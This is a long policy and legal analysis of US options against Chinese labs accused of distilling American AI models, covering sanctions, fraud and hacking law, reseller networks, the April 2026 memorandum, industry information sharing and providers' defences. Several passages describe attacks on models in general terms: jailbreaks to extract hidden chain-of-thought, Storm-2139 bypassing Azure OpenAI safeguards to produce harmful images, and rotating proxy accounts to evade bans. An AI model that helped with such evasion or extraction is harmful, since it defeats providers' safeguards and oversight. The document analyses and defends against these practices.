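The exemption also does not protect some exports that export-control law already restricts. If BIS could establish that certain answers were controlled technology, the Treasury might be able to prohibit them too. BIS would then have to win the argument about what counts as an export, an argument that sanctions were supposed to avoid.

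The exemption could make it harder for the Treasury to stop Americans from downloading K3 than to cut off Moonshot's access to Claude. The exemption covers imports, and published weights are complete before anyone downloads them. The Treasury could argue that weights are working software and that people learn nothing by reading them. No court appears to have decided the question.

### Customers whom the provider cannot identify

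A sanctions order, like a narrower export order, would require Anthropic to refuse service to Moonshot, which Anthropic already tries to keep out. Sanctions would have more effect where an American provider knowingly serves a Chinese group. For example, if the Treasury blocked Alibaba, OpenAI and Google could no longer sell to Alibaba's subsidiaries in Singapore.

Sanctions would also give every provider a stronger reason to investigate. In October 2026 the American company Extreme Networks agreed to pay the Treasury $1.53 million over exports to a Russian missile manufacturer, according to Steptoe. The Treasury had not yet sanctioned the manufacturer by name when the exports began in 2018, but a sanctioned company owned most of it. Extreme approved nine purchase orders that falsely listed another Russian company as the end user, even though several showed the manufacturer's email addresses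 or its Moscow office.

A model provider could face a similar penalty for ignoring signs of coordination between accounts, but it would have to check thousands of accounts instead of nine orders. Even a provider that follows up every warning sign it sees can miss a well-disguised customer.

Blocking a reseller looks more promising than blocking a laboratory. A reseller may take payment from Chinese users in yuan, but it still has to pay the American provider, usually through a bank or card company that checks names against the Treasury's list. If the Treasury also blocked the owner personally, any new company that was at least half theirs would be blocked too. The owner could still put a new company in someone else's name, so the government would have to keep investigating after the first designation.

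Sanctions on individual engineers would probably matter less. Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, which gives the government names to investigate. An engineer in Beijing with no American assets might hardly notice being sanctioned. One who hoped to work for an American company or hold a foreign bank account would have more to lose. Khawam sees sanctioning individuals as a way to warn a laboratory without blocking it.

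### Americans who use Moonshot's models

Moonshot had promised to publish K3's full weights on 27 July, less than a week after Bessent first threatened sanctions. Sanctions imposed in August could have deprived Moonshot of money and partners, but the Treasury could not have removed the weights from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

Sanctions might still affect the Americans who run those copies. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service has offered K2.5 to customers. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, Anysphere could not pay Moonshot for support, give it code or arrange early access to its next model, and Amazon could not share revenue with it. It is less clear whether either company could keep running weights it already had.

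If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, the legality of using K3 in the United States would depend partly on whether Moonshot still has a property interest in the published model. Moonshot released the weights under a licence, so the Treasury could say that anyone who relies on that licence is dealing in Moonshot's property. An American company using K3 could reply that it already has its copy, pays Moonshot nothing and needs nothing more from it. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block certain programs of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, because nobody could own or control them. K3 is different because Moonshot may still hold rights in it, but the ruling would give American users an argument.

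Many companies would not wait for a court to decide. A large cloud company has little reason to risk a penalty over one of its many models, and might remove Kimi the same day. The Treasury could prevent this by issuing a general licence allowing Americans to use weights already published. That would fit the administration's stated support for open models but reduce the commercial damage to Moonshot.

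The US government has other ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and told federal vendors to keep those products out of their systems, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (26 October 2026). The order covers AI tools built on DeepSeek's open-source code, and Steptoe expects it to deter companies that want federal contracts from using DeepSeek's models for any purpose.

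The department said it was concerned that DeepSeek could send government employees' data to servers in China. This is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's app but a weaker one for banning a downloaded copy of its model, which can run on an American server without contacting DeepSeek. The order shows that the government can reduce demand for an open model without recalling it, though it does not punish distillation.

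In July the administration was reported to be considering a total ban on Chinese open-source models. Axios says it had also considered Entity List designations, which would "effectively cut off" American access without a licence. This overstates their effect, because a listing does not restrict downloads. A ban on the models would need a different legal basis. If that basis were IEEPA, the law's exemption for informational materials would be an obstacle.

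Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor as saying that "you can’t stop software at the border" and that the remedy is to strengthen American defences. This is persuasive for models that are already public, but sanctions might still deter Moonshot from distilling the next American model.

### Chinese retaliation

Beijing has few ways to retaliate directly against American AI developers, because they sell little in China. Khawam expects it to restrict exports of critical minerals instead, as it has done before. Research he cites from the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths, a step needed before manufacturers can use them, and little protection against a long interruption in supply. Sanctions meant to help Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore harm American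 companies that have nothing to do with AI.

China's reaction to the Ding sanctions was milder. The commerce ministry called them "egregious" and promised "necessary measures". A week later it published draft rules that would let it punish foreigners for infringing Chinese trade secrets when the infringement endangers the country's security or development. The ministry could stop them from investing in China or trading with it, and bar their staff from entering. It could act on a "real threat" before any harm occurred, and lift the measures if the foreign company stopped the infringement or paid compensation.

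The timing suggests retaliation, but Beijing may already have been planning the rules, since it had widened its trade-secret protections in June. Its response is also a poor guide to how it would react to sanctions on Moonshot. The five companies in the Ding case were a small start-up, an investor and its affiliates, and the sanctions mainly restricted American investment in them. Full blocking sanctions on one of China's leading AI developers would be a much greater provocation.

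Khawam thinks the government can limit the danger by tying each step to documented conduct. CNAS wants the State Department to tell Beijing and the labs in advance which conduct would lead to sanctions. Kratsios's accusation did not meet Khawam's standard, because he described the conduct but published nothing to support the accusation. When Bessent threatened sanctions, he did not say what Moonshot would have to do to avoid them.

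### The leverage in a threat

Khawam argues against blocking the labs immediately, because the government would be using its strongest measure before asking for anything in return. A lab that still has American business to lose may agree to stop distilling and dismantle its false accounts, but it has less reason to cooperate once that business is gone.

Sanctions could not recall K3, but they could make Moonshot's next planned flagship, Kimi K4, harder to train and sell, because the company uses overseas computing and has American cloud companies among its distributors. One person familiar with Moonshot's operations expects K4 around the middle of 2027.

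The withheld DeepSeek listing also makes the threat of sanctions less believable. Hamit pointed out in July that the dispute over K3 might complicate a meeting between Trump and Xi expected in September, which gave Washington another reason to wait. If laboratories expect such delays, the government gains little leverage by waiting, while the laboratories publish more models.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Bessent's threat reduced distillation. Much of the activity in Anthropic's September report probably took place before he spoke. The people who described the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot blamed measures that Washington and the companies had put into effect rather than the threat, though a laboratory might not admit that a threat had worked.

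## Prosecutions and lawsuits against account resellers and developers

An American company can go to court on its own, whereas sanctions need a decision from the president. On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft accused them of selling and using stolen access to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. It calls the group Storm-2139.

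### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network used login details that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online, bypassed the AI service's safeguards and resold the access. Buyers wanted forbidden images rather than training data, and they made thousands of harmful ones, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The case still bears on distillation because the network sold access to an American model to people the provider had never agreed to serve.

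In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It placed others in Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. It had also identified members in Illinois and Florida, but kept their names back to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) makes these claims:

- Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, the defendants entered Microsoft's computers without authorisation and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.
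- Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, they broke the technical locks on copyrighted works. The works in question were Microsoft's own software, not the pictures. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million, on each of two counts.
- Under trademark law, they spread images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source.
- Under the racketeering statute known as RICO, they ran a joint enterprise through wire fraud and the misuse of access codes. A plaintiff who wins on this claim can collect triple damages.
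- Under Virginia law, they trespassed on Microsoft's computers and interfered with its contracts.

Microsoft also had to persuade the court that the court had jurisdiction over defendants on four continents. It argued that one of the group's web addresses depended on a registry in Reston, Virginia, that the group had copied images to a computer in the state, and that in any case the defendants had chosen to use American servers. A laboratory in Hangzhou that sends millions of prompts to California would face a similar argument.

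The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. After the court unsealed the filings in January, some members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse their associates, and others published the lawyers' personal details.

By Microsoft's own assessment in a later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, it dismantled the group's system and cut off its revenue. In its complaint, Microsoft also credits a simpler step, saying the group would have kept using the stolen credentials after September 2024 if the company had not cancelled and replaced them.

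The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that by February 2025 Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad. The later summary mentions no arrest, damages or final judgment in the case, though it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt after other Microsoft suits.

### What resellers do

A reseller holds accounts with American providers and passes its customers' prompts through them, so the provider sees the reseller's account and server but not the customer. Most customers are probably not distilling the models. CNAS describes a broad range of Chinese developers and researchers who want American models for coding, translation and drafting, and their ordinary questions make a distillation campaign harder to detect.

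The business is large and fairly open. Sellers advertise on Chinese shopping sites, where the leading offer of access to Claude has recorded more than 50,000 transactions. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, one wholesaler supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day. Another advertises model distillation as a use for its service. CNAS found that this second company lists the cost of account bans among its operating expenses.

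Many of the servers that relay this traffic are in Hong Kong and Singapore. A prompt sent from Shanghai can reach an American provider from a Singapore IP address, and OpenAI and Google sell openly in Singapore. CNAS scanned the internet for software that resellers commonly use and found a disproportionate share of it in the two cities. Even if the people running a server live elsewhere, local police can seize it and ask the hosting company who pays for it.

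### Breach of the provider's terms

A laboratory that accepts OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms and then trains a rival model on their models' answers has probably broken a contract. To win damages, the provider would have to prove that an agreement existed, that the laboratory broke it and that the breach caused a loss.

It is difficult to prove that a lab had a contract with the provider if a reseller opened the account, because the lab may never have accepted the provider's terms. The reseller is easier to sue. Microsoft's customer agreement, for example, forbids customers from renting out or sublicensing its products. A provider with similar terms could then accuse the lab of encouraging the reseller to breach them.

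Loss is also hard to prove. The account holder may have paid for every answer, and nobody can say how much of a Chinese model's later revenue came from those answers. Copyright law may also be an obstacle. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the social network X against a company that had collected its users' public posts in bulk. He objected that X was using its terms to control copying of material it did not own. OpenAI and Anthropic don't claim to own their models' answers either, since their terms give the customer whatever rights exist in them.

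Even a clear breach of contract is not a crime. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies urged Congress to make intentional distillation a crime when it violates a provider's terms, according to Just Security. His request suggests that prosecutors cannot already charge it.

### Unauthorised access to a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. According to Just Security, it may fit distillation better than trade-secret law does, because the labs allegedly used false credentials to get past access limits.

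Storm-2139 is the easy case because its members used other people's keys. Distillers usually use keys that the provider issued to them, although they lied to get them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for a bribe had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database for other purposes. By that reasoning, a person who uses a valid account for forbidden training is not hacking under the act.

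Prosecutors have a better argument that access was unauthorised if it continued after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court found that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. Anthropic says that when it closed distillers' accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Someone who returns under another name after being banned can't easily claim to have permission. But the person who returned may have been the reseller, and to charge the laboratory, a prosecutor would have to show that its staff knew about the bans.

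### Fraud

Wire fraud may be the strongest charge. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant intended to defraud someone of money or property, made false statements that mattered to the victim, and used interstate or international communications to do it. A false identity on an account is a false statement, and Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies shows that the customer's real identity would have mattered to it.

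A distiller's obvious defence to a wire fraud charge is that Anthropic was paid. Storm-2139, by contrast, caused a clear loss by spending credit that other customers had bought. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), however, the Supreme Court held that a person who uses an important lie to draw someone into a transaction can be guilty of wire fraud without meaning to cause a financial loss. That ruling helps prosecutors pursue a distiller who paid full price. The distiller could still argue that a model's answers are not "property", a word the court has read narrowly in fraud cases.

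Some distillers may not have paid full price. The House committee says resellers offer Claude at a fraction of what Anthropic charges. The low prices could have an innocent explanation, such as a discount, but someone in the chain may be cheating Anthropic of money, which would be a much more familiar kind of fraud.

A related law covers "access devices", meaning card numbers, account codes and similar things that can be used to buy goods or services. It applies to codes obtained with intent to defraud as well as stolen ones. The law is particularly well suited to cases against resellers, because their business is selling such codes. Microsoft relied on it in its racketeering claim, although its evidence concerned stolen codes.

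The fraud and hacking theories depend on how a laboratory got the answers, not on what it did with them. Lying to open thousands of accounts could be fraud even if the laboratory threw every answer away. If it instead bought the same answers under its own name and trained a model on them, it would probably be liable only for breach of contract. OpenAI knew that the users whose accounts it suspended in June 2026 were affiliated with Alibaba, so a fraud charge would be hard to bring unless they had lied about something else. Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts would support a fraud charge much better.

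### Trade secrets

Federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has value because others don't know it. The owner must also show that somebody acquired, used or disclosed it improperly.

A single answer fails the first test, because the provider shows it to a customer who is generally free to publish it. The provider could argue instead that the secret is the model's overall behaviour, which no ordinary customer sees enough of to reproduce. A 2020 federal appeals court ruling about an insurance database gives this argument some support. Anyone could get a quotation from the database online, but the defendants used software to collect millions of them. The court held that taking so many could be misappropriation even though each quotation was public. The analogy is imperfect, since the defendants copied part of an existing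 database, whereas a distiller asks a model to write new text.

Hidden reasoning is a better candidate because the provider tries to keep it secret. If a lab tricked a model into revealing its full chain of thought, the provider would still need to prove that the lab had succeeded.

Trade secret law also does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. A manufacturer may buy a rival's machine and take it apart to learn how it works, and a laboratory that distills a model can claim to have done the same. But the law does count misrepresentation as improper, and a court would probably not ignore tens of thousands of false accounts. So how a laboratory gained access matters here too, although the provider must first convince the court that there was a secret.

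To prove economic espionage, the more serious offence, a prosecutor would have to show that the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government or its agents. A judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions even though he had taken confidential documents from Google. An espionage case based on answers that Claude gave to paying users would probably be even weaker.

### Copyright in machine-written text

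A copyright claim requires an original work that the plaintiff owns and the defendant copied. American law recognises only human authors. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in 2025 when it refused copyright for a picture that the applicant said a machine had made on its own. Copyright therefore probably does not protect a reply that Claude writes without creative input from a person. If a customer contributed enough to be an author, the rights would belong to that customer, in this case the distiller.

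Copyright also does not cover most of what labs want from a teacher model, because it protects the words of a solution but not the method behind it. Suing could also undermine a developer's own defence against authors and publishers. Several American developers argue in court that training on copyrighted text is fair use, so they could not comfortably argue that training on their own models' text is infringement.

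Microsoft's suit suggests a way around the problem, because it relied on copyright in the software that ran Microsoft's service. A provider could claim that a distiller bypassed the access controls on such software. As with the CFAA, however, this is easy to argue if the distiller used a stolen key, but much harder if the provider issued the key to someone who lied to get it.

### The charge of hypocrisy

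Critics say the American companies are complaining about something they did themselves. The companies trained their models on text from websites and books without asking permission, sometimes against the sites' terms. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The same charge appeared in China, in the Fudan University essay.

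Joe Khawam, writing in Just Security, rejects the comparison between the Chinese laboratories' conduct and copyright infringement by American developers. The laboratories allegedly used tens of thousands of false accounts to get around deliberate access limits, and they work in a country where commercial AI can pass to the military. He adds that copyright holders can sue American developers for infringement in American courts. He also says the government's interest in security does not depend on whether Anthropic behaved well.

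His point about the courts is good. The writers who sued Anthropic over pirated books got a settlement, while Anthropic would struggle to collect anything from a laboratory in Beijing. The point about false accounts is also convincing, but it explains only why the deception was wrong, not why a Chinese laboratory should need permission to learn from Claude's text when Anthropic did not think it needed permission to learn from other people's. The military argument does not answer that question either, because it would apply equally to a laboratory that had paid and given its real name.

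An American prosecutor could avoid most of this dispute by charging only the fraud. A law like the one Jensen proposed would revive the dispute, because making it a crime to break a site's terms could embarrass American developers too, unless Congress limited the law to AI models.

### Why indictments rarely reach a courtroom

A federal criminal trial cannot normally begin without the defendant. The United States has no extradition treaty with mainland China, which does not extradite its own citizens, and the US government suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. An indicted DeepSeek researcher could therefore avoid trial by staying in China. Prosecutors would also need evidence from inside the lab to show who ordered the campaign and what happened to the answers, and Chinese authorities would be unlikely to provide it.

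Prosecutors have done better with chip smuggling, because somebody has to obtain the chips from a supplier. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to the House committee. Four months earlier, a group in Florida had allegedly used a property company as a front. The Super Micro co-founder had a great deal to lose in the United States. Ding was also in the country, working in California, when he took Google's files.

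A reseller may have helpers in America, even though distillation doesn't require a physical presence there. Storm-2139 had members in two US states, and the House committee says one Chinese reseller appears to use accounts tied to American universities. If people at those universities knowingly sold their access, the Justice Department could charge them without a foreign government's help, and they would also be useful witnesses.

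An indictment has some effect even if the case never goes to trial. The defendant risks arrest when travelling to a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States, which matters to a researcher who attends conferences abroad. The indictment would also make more of the evidence public than Anthropic has published, though prosecutors might withhold some.

In April 2026 the House committee was still recommending that the State Department refer suitable cases to prosecutors for possible charges under the CFAA and the Economic Espionage Act. The committee used "steal" broadly and admitted that some of the conduct exploits "newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly".

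### Using a lawsuit to find the customer

Unlike most of the other measures, a civil suit can help a provider learn who its customers were. Microsoft sued ten people without knowing their names, and says it identified several of them through "investigation and discovery". In discovery, a court can order people outside the case to hand over evidence.

Anthropic or OpenAI could do the same. CNAS points out that some American routing services, which pass customers' requests to many models, hold records that would link a request to its sender but have no duty to share them. A subpoena could require them to. It would be less useful against a reseller in China or a lab that runs its own routing software, because neither leaves such records with an American company.

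A suit may also interrupt the supply of accounts. In December 2023 Microsoft acted against Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. The company seized the group's websites and reports that sign-up traffic then fell by about 60%. The figure is Microsoft's own and covers only the immediate aftermath, and other sellers may have replaced the group later. The case is a closer parallel to distillation than Storm-2139 is, because Storm-1152 sold accounts opened under false pretences.

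Such a victory may not last. Google won a case in New York against the Russian operators of Glupteba, a network of infected computers, and the judge ordered them and their American lawyer to pay Google's legal fees. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* acknowledges that the operators had nonetheless resumed some activity. A reseller that already budgets for bans could treat losing a web address as another expense.

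### Proposals to act against resellers

CNAS wants several departments to act against resellers at the same time. A reseller might escape an Entity List designation or blocking sanctions by reopening under another name, so CNAS would also involve banks and foreign governments.

The Treasury would warn banks through its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects reports of suspicious payments. CNAS suggests that payments for fraudulent accounts could amount to money laundering. A warning would cost little and might work where a provider's own checks fail, since a bank can see when one customer pays for hundreds of AI accounts. It would be less effective against resellers who pay Anthropic with cards from foreign banks, because American rules mainly bind American institutions. In those cases, the American companies that process card payments would be the most likely to notice.

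The Justice and Homeland Security departments would ask governments of countries where resellers operate for help with evidence and arrests, and the State Department would press those governments to enforce their own laws. Such requests generally work best when the conduct is a crime in both countries. American officials should therefore describe it as fraud or unauthorised computer access, which most countries already punish, and avoid the word "distillation".

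Singapore seems the most promising partner. In February 2025 its police searched 22 locations and arrested nine people over servers with Nvidia chips that had gone to China under a false customer's name. A reseller that lies to an American AI company is doing something similar, though Singapore might be less eager to pursue it if the customers included local subsidiaries of Alibaba or Tencent. Hong Kong is less likely to cooperate while its government and Washington are on poor terms.

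Beijing's position may be less settled than its public statements suggest. In 2023 a Chinese newspaper reported that people who sold access to ChatGPT might be running an illegal business under Chinese law. Chinese regulators would find it easier to grant a request to close a shop that sells fraudulent accounts than one to punish DeepSeek. They might still refuse, because Chinese developers depend on such shops for models they can't buy directly. According to one reseller's publicity, these developers include some of the country's largest companies.

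## The April 2026 White House memorandum and the companies' own defences

A reseller that loses its accounts to a lawsuit or a ban can often open new ones, so American developers depend heavily on their own defences. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, that mainly offered developers help with those defences. It was the US government's first formal response to distillation, and Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints.

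### What Kratsios promised

Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He said they used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. According to ASIS International, he also warned that they could release products that appeared to match American ones "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. Three security agencies made a stronger claim in September, when they called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese model development.

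Kratsios made four commitments on the administration's behalf:

- It would share information with American AI companies about distillation campaigns, including who was behind them and what tactics they used.
- It would help the companies coordinate with one another.
- It would work with industry on best practices for detecting campaigns, limiting them and repairing the damage.
- It would "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

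Only the last commitment concerns consequences for the laboratories, and in it Kratsios promised to consider measures without imposing any.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, was "underwhelmed" by the plan and compared it to the ineffective measures Washington had used during two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He thought it would make some difference but expected the Chinese labs to work hard to overcome it, because the technology matters so much to them. He complained mainly that Kratsios had left out chip controls, which Uren considers the government's most effective tool. He suggested that the administration might have wanted to avoid a quarrel before Trump's meeting with Xi in May.

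IAPS also noticed the omission of chips, and pointed out that Kratsios had not addressed Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres or said which legal powers the government would use to punish distillers. BIS dealt with overseas data centres in its November rule, and Bessent raised sanctions and the Entity List in July.

### The messages to Beijing and other governments

On 24 April, the day after Kratsios sent the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Kratsios had not named any companies. Uren cites a Reuters report that the department's cable also mentioned a démarche, a formal diplomatic statement of concern, to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's accusations as "pure slander".

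Many resellers' servers are outside China, which gave American diplomats a practical reason to approach other governments. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Joe Khawam argues that the United States cannot disrupt the resellers' networks without help from allies and partners. But the cable, as reported, was about the Chinese laboratories. Police in Singapore can do little about DeepSeek, but they could investigate a local company that sells false accounts if American officials identified it.

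### What the government has done since

Trump set a deadline for the offer of help in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mostly covers military and intelligence uses of AI. One provision requires the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to protect America's most advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that he signed the memorandum on a Friday, which was 5 June, so the deadline was 3 October.

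The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping companies vet their staff, and running joint exercises in which government and company experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Trump did not require the agencies to announce the partnerships, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the agencies met the deadline. He also told the secretary of state to develop a strategy for sharing intelligence on foreign AI with allies, but set no deadline.

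The clearest public result is the September advisory on six Chinese companies, which described how they had disguised their requests. This closely matches the first commitment, though companies such as Anthropic may have supplied some of the information. The government's progress on coordination and best practices is less clear.

### What a single company can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see each request's prompt, the account and payment details behind it, the network address it came from, and how the customer behaves over time. But American models are also available through cloud companies. If a laboratory sent a million coding prompts to an OpenAI model through OpenAI, another million through Microsoft and another million through Amazon, each company would see only a third of the campaign and might mistake that third for the work of a large software business.

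Privacy promises make it harder to put these fragments together. Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its cloud service that it will not share their prompts or Claude's answers with Anthropic. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want that promise, but it means Anthropic may see little or nothing of a distillation campaign that passes through Amazon.

Amazon itself could look for the campaign, but CNAS argues that cloud companies have less reason to do so because they sell access to many developers' models and do not depend on any one developer staying ahead. Their privacy commitments may also restrict how their security staff use the data, and complicated contracts can leave it unclear whether the cloud company or the developer is responsible for stopping distillers.

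The government can help developers find out who is behind linked accounts. Anthropic, for example, may know that several hundred accounts belong together but not who controls them, while the NSA may know from its own intelligence that the company paying for them has ties to a particular laboratory. CNAS wants the NSA to pass on such information, mostly in unclassified form, as it already does for defence contractors. Under the proposal, the government would also sponsor security clearances for a few employees at each major AI developer and cloud company so that they could receive classified material.

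Many smaller developers cannot afford a team of investigators, so they need different help. CNAS names World Labs and Chai Discovery, which build specialised models, as possible targets. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to publish advice on checking business customers and spotting unusual traffic. The advice would have to stay fairly general, since distillers could read it.

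### The Frontier Model Forum and antitrust law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share some security information. Its February 2026 issue brief defined adversarial distillation and its methods but recommended no defences, according to *The Hydra Account Problem*, a blog post by Didit, which sells identity checks. In April, Bloomberg reported that members still shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to share.

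CNAS wants to build on the forum and add members. In June it noted that Elon Musk's xAI did not belong, and it proposed admitting American routing services that pass customers' requests to many models. Members would exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, so that two companies could discover they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Technology companies already use a similar system to find copies of terrorist videos. But distillers often vary their prompts, so the codes would also have to match when prompts were merely similar.

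Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts judge most exchanges of information under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Khawam, writing in Just Security, thinks narrow sharing about distillation would probably pass this test. But a company's lawyers would have to analyse each case, and he expects cautious lawyers to slow the sharing while distillers change their methods.

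He wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to do what they did for cybersecurity in 2014, when they declared that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that the information was technical and limited and did not include commercially sensitive matters such as prices. Congress turned this into a legal exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

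The precedent is useful but only partly fits distillation. The system was designed for malware and break-ins, whereas a distiller abuses a service it may be paying for. Distillers, unlike most hackers, are also competitors. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchanged names of suspected distillers and all agreed to cut them off, an American start-up listed by mistake could complain that the three largest companies in its industry had organised a boycott. The agencies could reduce this risk by approving the exchange of technical evidence but leaving each company to decide independently whom to serve. IAPS also warns that any exemption must preserve competition.

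Khawam's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, asked the two agencies for joint guidance in the spring. The agencies had apparently not issued it by 2 June, when CNAS also recommended it. On 10 June, Anthropic asked senators to make it easier for labs to share threat information. It is unclear whether the agencies have acted since.

### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and accounts. One exception lets a provider disclose information to protect its own rights or property. CNAS says it is unsettled whether this exception covers regular sharing across an industry. The exception fits well when Anthropic gives the FBI evidence about people copying Claude, but less well when Anthropic gives OpenAI evidence that would mainly protect GPT.

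The act seems more permissive about account records than CNAS implies. Another provision (18 U.S.C. § 2702(c)(6)) lets a provider give records, though not the contents of messages, to anyone except a government body. So Anthropic could probably tell OpenAI which network addresses a group of accounts had used. Prompts are contents, and disclosing them is harder to justify. Hashes are harder to classify, because a company computes them from a customer's words but nobody can easily recover the words from them. CNAS counts hashes as non-content, and a company would probably want the Justice Department to confirm this before sharing millions of them.

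Guidance can only explain the exceptions that Congress wrote. If a court decided that those exceptions did not cover hashes, the companies would need a new law.

### How the companies protect their models

The simplest defence is to find out who a customer is before giving them much access. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had often exploited. The checks make false identities more expensive to create, but they cannot stop someone from using an account that an honest customer opened and then sold.

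The companies also look for coordination between accounts and use classifiers to screen individual prompts. Many developers show users only a summary of a model's chain of thought, but distillers try to trick models into revealing the full reasoning, so developers now spend much of their effort keeping it hidden.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning that a model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

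The fall is impressive, and OpenAI made the test harder by letting the attackers adapt to its defences instead of using a fixed set of attacks. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and people with a strong commercial motive may find approaches that its automated attackers did not. Even a perfect score would not end distillation, because users can still see final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of software tools. OpenAI treats this visible material as the baseline in its research on how much a student model can learn from a teacher model.

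OpenAI also gives a safety reason for its defences. A student model trained on harmless coding answers may pick up skills useful for cyberattacks, and its developer may release it without the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic makes a similar argument about Zhipu, which it says distilled cyber skills from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3.

### Anthropic's October figures

In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which it posted on 12 October, the company said early evidence suggested that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three main defences:

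- Anthropic restricts how Claude's reasoning can move between accounts, which makes it harder to collect through a reseller's network.
- A two-stage classifier blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning.
- Anthropic bans persistent offenders, caps their usage or charges them for requests that it blocks.

Anthropic says the protection is "roughly as robust" as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

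Anthropic's headline reduction of 90% to 99% applies to Claude's reasoning, not to everything Claude writes. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a more precise version of the figure, in which distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens" than before. A laboratory that wants finished code, or wants Claude to grade its student model's work, may have lost much less. The bans would still affect it, but Anthropic's figure doesn't show by how much.

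KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited the reported reduction and that Anthropic measured only its own platform. Distillers may have moved to another provider. Anthropic also cannot count attacks it does not detect, so if some distillers have become better at hiding, the true reduction would be smaller than the measured one. The company acknowledges that it does not know how long its defences will hold against new methods, and that cloud platforms and other developers need to act as well.

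### Whether defences can change a laboratory's incentives

Khawam argues that "private defenses alone cannot change the incentive structure" for Chinese laboratories, because they gain a great deal from distillation and risk very little. He thinks only the government can impose consequences serious enough to deter them. IAPS agrees that companies can't impose such consequences themselves.

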